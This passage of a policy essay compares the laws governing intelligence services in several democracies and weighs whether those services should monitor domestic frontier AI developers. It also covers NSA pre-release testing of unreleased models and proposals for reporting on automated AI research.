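This matters for AI because the leading developers are American. By statute, CSE and ASD could try to find out what Anthropic or OpenAI is about to release. But the NSA supplies far more intelligence than either agency could replace, and neither government is likely to risk that supply to learn about unreleased models. Custom thus discourages the agencies from studying the most advanced laboratories, and the law stops them from studying those in their own countries, but neither restriction applies to Chinese laboratories such as those in Hangzhou.

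Germany and France are outside the group and have made no comparable promise, but both depend on American warnings about terrorism and cyberattacks, which gives them reason to be careful. After the Snowden leaks, Berlin sought a mutual no-spying agreement with Washington but did not get one. No such agreement prevents the BND from studying a Californian developer, or the NSA from studying Alderbrook in Munich.

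## Other democracies and proposals to change the rule

Germany, France, Canada and Australia may be unusual. Another democracy's law might give an intelligence service the regular task of following domestic AI developers, including those it doesn't suspect of anything. The obvious places to look for such a law are the United States and the United Kingdom, where most of the leading Western developers work, followed by countries where an intelligence service helps protect industrial technology.

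### The United States and the United Kingdom

American intelligence agencies work under *Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. Under the order, a company incorporated in the United States is a *US person* unless foreign governments direct and control it. Agencies may collect foreign intelligence inside the country, but not to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, so the NSA may not secretly collect OpenAI's test results merely to inform the president. On one reading this ban does not bind the FBI, but wiretaps and covert searches for intelligence purposes also require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and an ordinary developer is neither. Agencies may, however, collect information with the company's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civil body that examines models,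 also depends on consent. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often lend it versions with reduced safeguards so that it can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

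British law is looser on paper. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5, the domestic security service, the task of protecting national security, "in particular" against threats such as espionage, terrorism and sabotage. The words "in particular" leave the list open, and no statute defines national security, so a government lawyer could argue that a hidden dangerous model in London falls within MI5's task even if no foreign power or political motive is involved. Canadian law rules out that argument. Request 1 would be much harder to fit into the Act, because MI5's task is to protect against threats, and its separate economic purpose covers only threats from people outside the British Islands. An interception warrant requires both a minister and an independent judicial commissioner to accept that the measure is necessary and proportionate. The civil counterpart, the AI Security Institute in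 the science and technology ministry, has tested several models before release, with the developers' agreement.

### Services that guard industrial technology

| Country | Service and statute | What the role covers | Progress or leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service (NIS), under its own Act | Counter-intelligence, including against leaks of industrial and economic information | Leaks |
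| Japan | Public Security Intelligence Agency, under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act of 1952 | Organisations that may commit violent subversion; the agency also warns companies about technology leaks | Leaks, through warnings |
| Taiwan | Justice ministry's Investigation Bureau, which enforces the National Security Act | Theft of designated core technologies for foreign or hostile forces | Leaks |
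| Israel | Shin Bet, under the General Security Service Law of 2002 | Espionage, terrorism and similar threats, plus other tasks the government assigns | Leaks; progress only if assigned |
| Netherlands | General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 | People and organisations that may endanger the state, and security advice to vital companies | Leaks, unless the company is itself a suspected danger |

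South Korea gives its National Intelligence Service (NIS) the clearest role in industry. Under the country's industrial technology law, the government designates *national core technologies*, and a company that holds one must immediately report an actual or feared leak to the industry minister and to an intelligence or investigative agency. NIS officers may inspect sites and request documents when their counter-intelligence work requires it. If the government designated frontier training methods, the NIS would know which Korean developers had something worth stealing, and after a theft it would see much of that technology. But companies have to report only actual or feared leaks. In December 2020 parliament also removed the collection of domestic security information from the service's tasks, so keeping a regular file on a law-abiding developer's next model would restore roughly what lawmakers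 abolished.

Dutch law could be more useful for Request 3. The AIVD may investigate organisations whose aims or activities give serious reason to suspect that they endanger the democratic order, security or "other weighty interests" of the state. The clause requires neither a foreign power nor a political motive, so an employee's credible account of a hidden bioweapons model might satisfy it. It is debatable whether a reckless laboratory endangers the security *of the state*, as opposed to public safety. Request 1 fails because technical progress is not a ground for suspicion.

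Israel's statute comes closest to letting the government set its security service's tasks freely. Besides its listed tasks, Shin Bet may work in any other area that the government assigns, with the approval of a parliamentary committee, to protect or promote interests vital to national security. On its face, this clause would let a cabinet assign Shin Bet to monitor the progress of Israeli AI developers. The clause's one serious test came in March 2020, when the government used it to have Shin Bet trace the contacts of coronavirus patients through their phones. The High Court ruled the following month that the clause could support this for a short time because the danger to the public was severe and immediate, but that the government needed a new statute to continue. On that reasoning, the clause might support a brief inquiry into a model that was about to cause a catastrophe, but it would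 be a poor basis for monitoring a company for years because ministers find its work important.

### What the NSA sees by agreement

The strongest candidate for a counterexample is an American practice that began in 2026 and rests on executive orders. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise a licensing scheme.

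The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that this could mean several things. The agency might use a model through the developer's own service, run a copy on government computers, or receive one for security testing. Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had yet supplied an unreleased model.

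The arrangement meets only a small part of Request 1. It measures hacking ability, but not skill in biology or the share of a developer's research that AI does. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so the NSA may never see a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers unless the developer chooses to ask for a ruling.

A second directive from the same month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps the distinction between foreign and domestic companies found in the laws of the other four countries. In it, the president told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collection on foreign AI. The memorandum also provides for partnerships with "willing" American developers. These may include threat intelligence, joint tests of models and help with vetting staff.

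In practice the NSA may have more influence than these documents suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He names no officials as sources for this, although Anthropic and OpenAI publicly confirmed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

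If the government has rejected models, its power to do so must come from something other than the June order. It may simply have persuaded the developers. It also has export controls, which the Commerce Department had already used against Anthropic earlier in the year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, recounts that the department barred the company from giving any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, access to two of its models. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. The government later lifted the restrictions, but developers that remember them may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the NSA.

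The intelligence agencies have also gained a role in AI policy. ABC News' *Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) reports that in October Donald Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force. The appointment gives Clayton no new right to secret information about companies. Under the 1981 White House order, the director's own office may collect information only openly or from public sources.

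### Proposals for more sight of automated research

Governments know least about how far developers have automated their own research, and most recent proposals try to change this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses "handoff" for the transfer of research work from people to a company's internal AI agents. Companies choose when to disclose this and how to measure it, and their published reports on individual models do not cover it. The paper proposes a minimum standard for reporting how far AI has taken over reviewing work and making decisions. Such reporting is useful because the share of code that AI writes, which companies like to quote, can mislead. A company where AI writes nearly all the code but people check every important change has kept more control than one where AI writes half the code and other AI agents check it.

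An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities that might follow once AI does most AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests measures that go beyond reporting. Accredited private auditors or government evaluation bodies could evaluate a system before the developer starts to use it internally, or could work inside the company to audit or supervise its research. The strictest rules would apply to the companies whose systems are best at AI research.

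*The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports from domestic developers on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection. It argues that if a government wants the option of restraining AI development, it has to know that dangerous systems are coming before they exist, and in particular before AI can automate AI research. The paper also recommends that governments track progress in other countries, which is familiar work for a foreign intelligence service.

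Opinions differ on whether the public should see the information as well. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, generally favours public disclosure and would reserve only some particularly sensitive details for the US government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. California has since put a version of this into law. As passed in 2025, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send the state's emergency-services office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. A company that makes no such assessment has nothing to summarise, but the law does cover models that never reach the market.

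Developers also say they want governments to see more. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* described early signs that AI was speeding up its own development and argued that effective governance requires visibility into how capabilities are evolving. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September would give the government much less visibility. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The government would learn only what the company's own directors passed on.

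These proposals rely on civil bodies, auditors or the public, and none would have an intelligence service secretly investigate a domestic developer. One possible exception is *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It recommends that intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". In arms control, unilateral monitoring means watching another state without its help, for example by satellite. The recommendation is also one of several on verification technology, so it probably concerns foreign data centres. The think tank would have CAISI, a civil body, lead the work on verification with industry.

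### The case for using the services

A full account of a frontier developer's research would be worth stealing, and intelligence services have vetted staff, classified networks and long experience of hostile spies. Developers have a mixed record on security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* notes that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI secrets. The services therefore have good reason to help developers protect themselves, but they can do so without holding the research. A civil body can also borrow secure facilities, and CAISI's agreements already provide for testing in classified environments. Intelligence services are also vulnerable to theft. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools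 apparently stolen from the NSA, and other attackers soon used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

The NSA's skill is a better argument, at least for some questions. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the top models and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. CAISI's record makes the claim about testing hard to accept. The claim about encryption is more plausible, because few people outside the NSA are equipped to judge a new attack on the codes that governments use. But code-breakers have no particular advantage in measuring automated research, which involves reading experiment logs and asking engineers who made which decision. Where the NSA has the right people, it can lend them, since the 1981 order allows intelligence agencies to provide experts and equipment to any other department.

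The remaining argument is that governments need warning. According to *The Closing Window*, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The encryption episode is the best real example of an early warning that worked. The developers told the NSA about the danger while it was still theoretical, so the agency could tell other organisations to switch to safer codes. This supports having a technically able recipient whom developers trust, but it is hardly evidence for spying on them.

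If a developer hides something, legally protected whistleblowers and an inspector who can demand records would probably uncover it, because a large training run involves many people and leaves traces in many systems. A small group of managers might still deceive both. An intelligence service would add most in that case, which is much narrower than Request 1. A legislature could allow this by giving the service a new legal purpose limited to grave danger to life, provided there is specific evidence of concealment and open inspection has failed or would let the company destroy the proof.

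### The case against

South Korea had reason to narrow its service's role at home because NIS agents had posted comments online to help the ruling party's candidate before the 2012 presidential election. A court later sent the service's former director to prison. AI developers are tempting targets for similar abuse because their products shape what people read and their managers sometimes quarrel with governments. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, according to Defense One. Officials in such a dispute would have an interest in reading the company's internal messages. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service".

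Defenders of the services can answer that civil departments abuse their powers as well. The export order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, so a developer that lends CAISI a model is dealing with a department that has already restricted it or a competitor. This is a fair reason not to assume that a civil body is harmless, but secret measures are still harder to challenge. Anthropic could not have sued over a wiretap it didn't know about, whereas it knew about the Pentagon's designation, sued, and persuaded a judge to block parts of it for a time.

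Secret collection could also deprive a government of information it now receives voluntarily. If Alderbrook's engineers learned that the domestic security service had recruited a colleague to report on the next model, they would probably stop talking freely to its officers about foreign spies, and the company might refuse to lend models to the national testing institute. Foreign customers might also leave. Making disclosure compulsory would secure documents and test results without relying on goodwill, but no law can make an engineer call an official because something looks odd.

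When the state buys from the companies it examines, it has a conflict of interest over their commercial secrets. The NSA uses AI models and wants a range of suppliers, so it might learn a developer's weaknesses as an examiner and use them to negotiate a lower price as a customer. Smaller companies may also suspect that the largest ones help to write the rules. The White House is not publishing the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The best reply is that governments have long handled such conflicts. Drug regulators and patent offices hold valuable secrets from competing companies, and they keep industry's trust by separating the staff who see the secrets from those who buy or invest. The June order does require confidentiality and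 protection of intellectual property, but a company has to trust an agency whose work is classified to comply.

A company would also find it hard to challenge a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The test is classified, so a developer cannot easily check the result. Both American orders also state that they create no rights enforceable against the government, though a developer in a voluntary scheme can withdraw.

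When an inquiry is secret, the company cannot object to it, and the usual substitute is independent approval. Canada already requires such approval for CSIS warrants, and a legislature could add a *special advocate*, a security-cleared lawyer who argues the absent company's side, as Canadian and British courts allow in some immigration cases. The legislature could also require the service to inform the company once secrecy is no longer needed. These safeguards work well when a judge must decide whether someone met a foreign agent. They would work less well for deciding whether test results showed that a model was dangerous, because the judge would need an independent expert, and many of the people qualified to advise work for the developers or for the service that wants the warrant.
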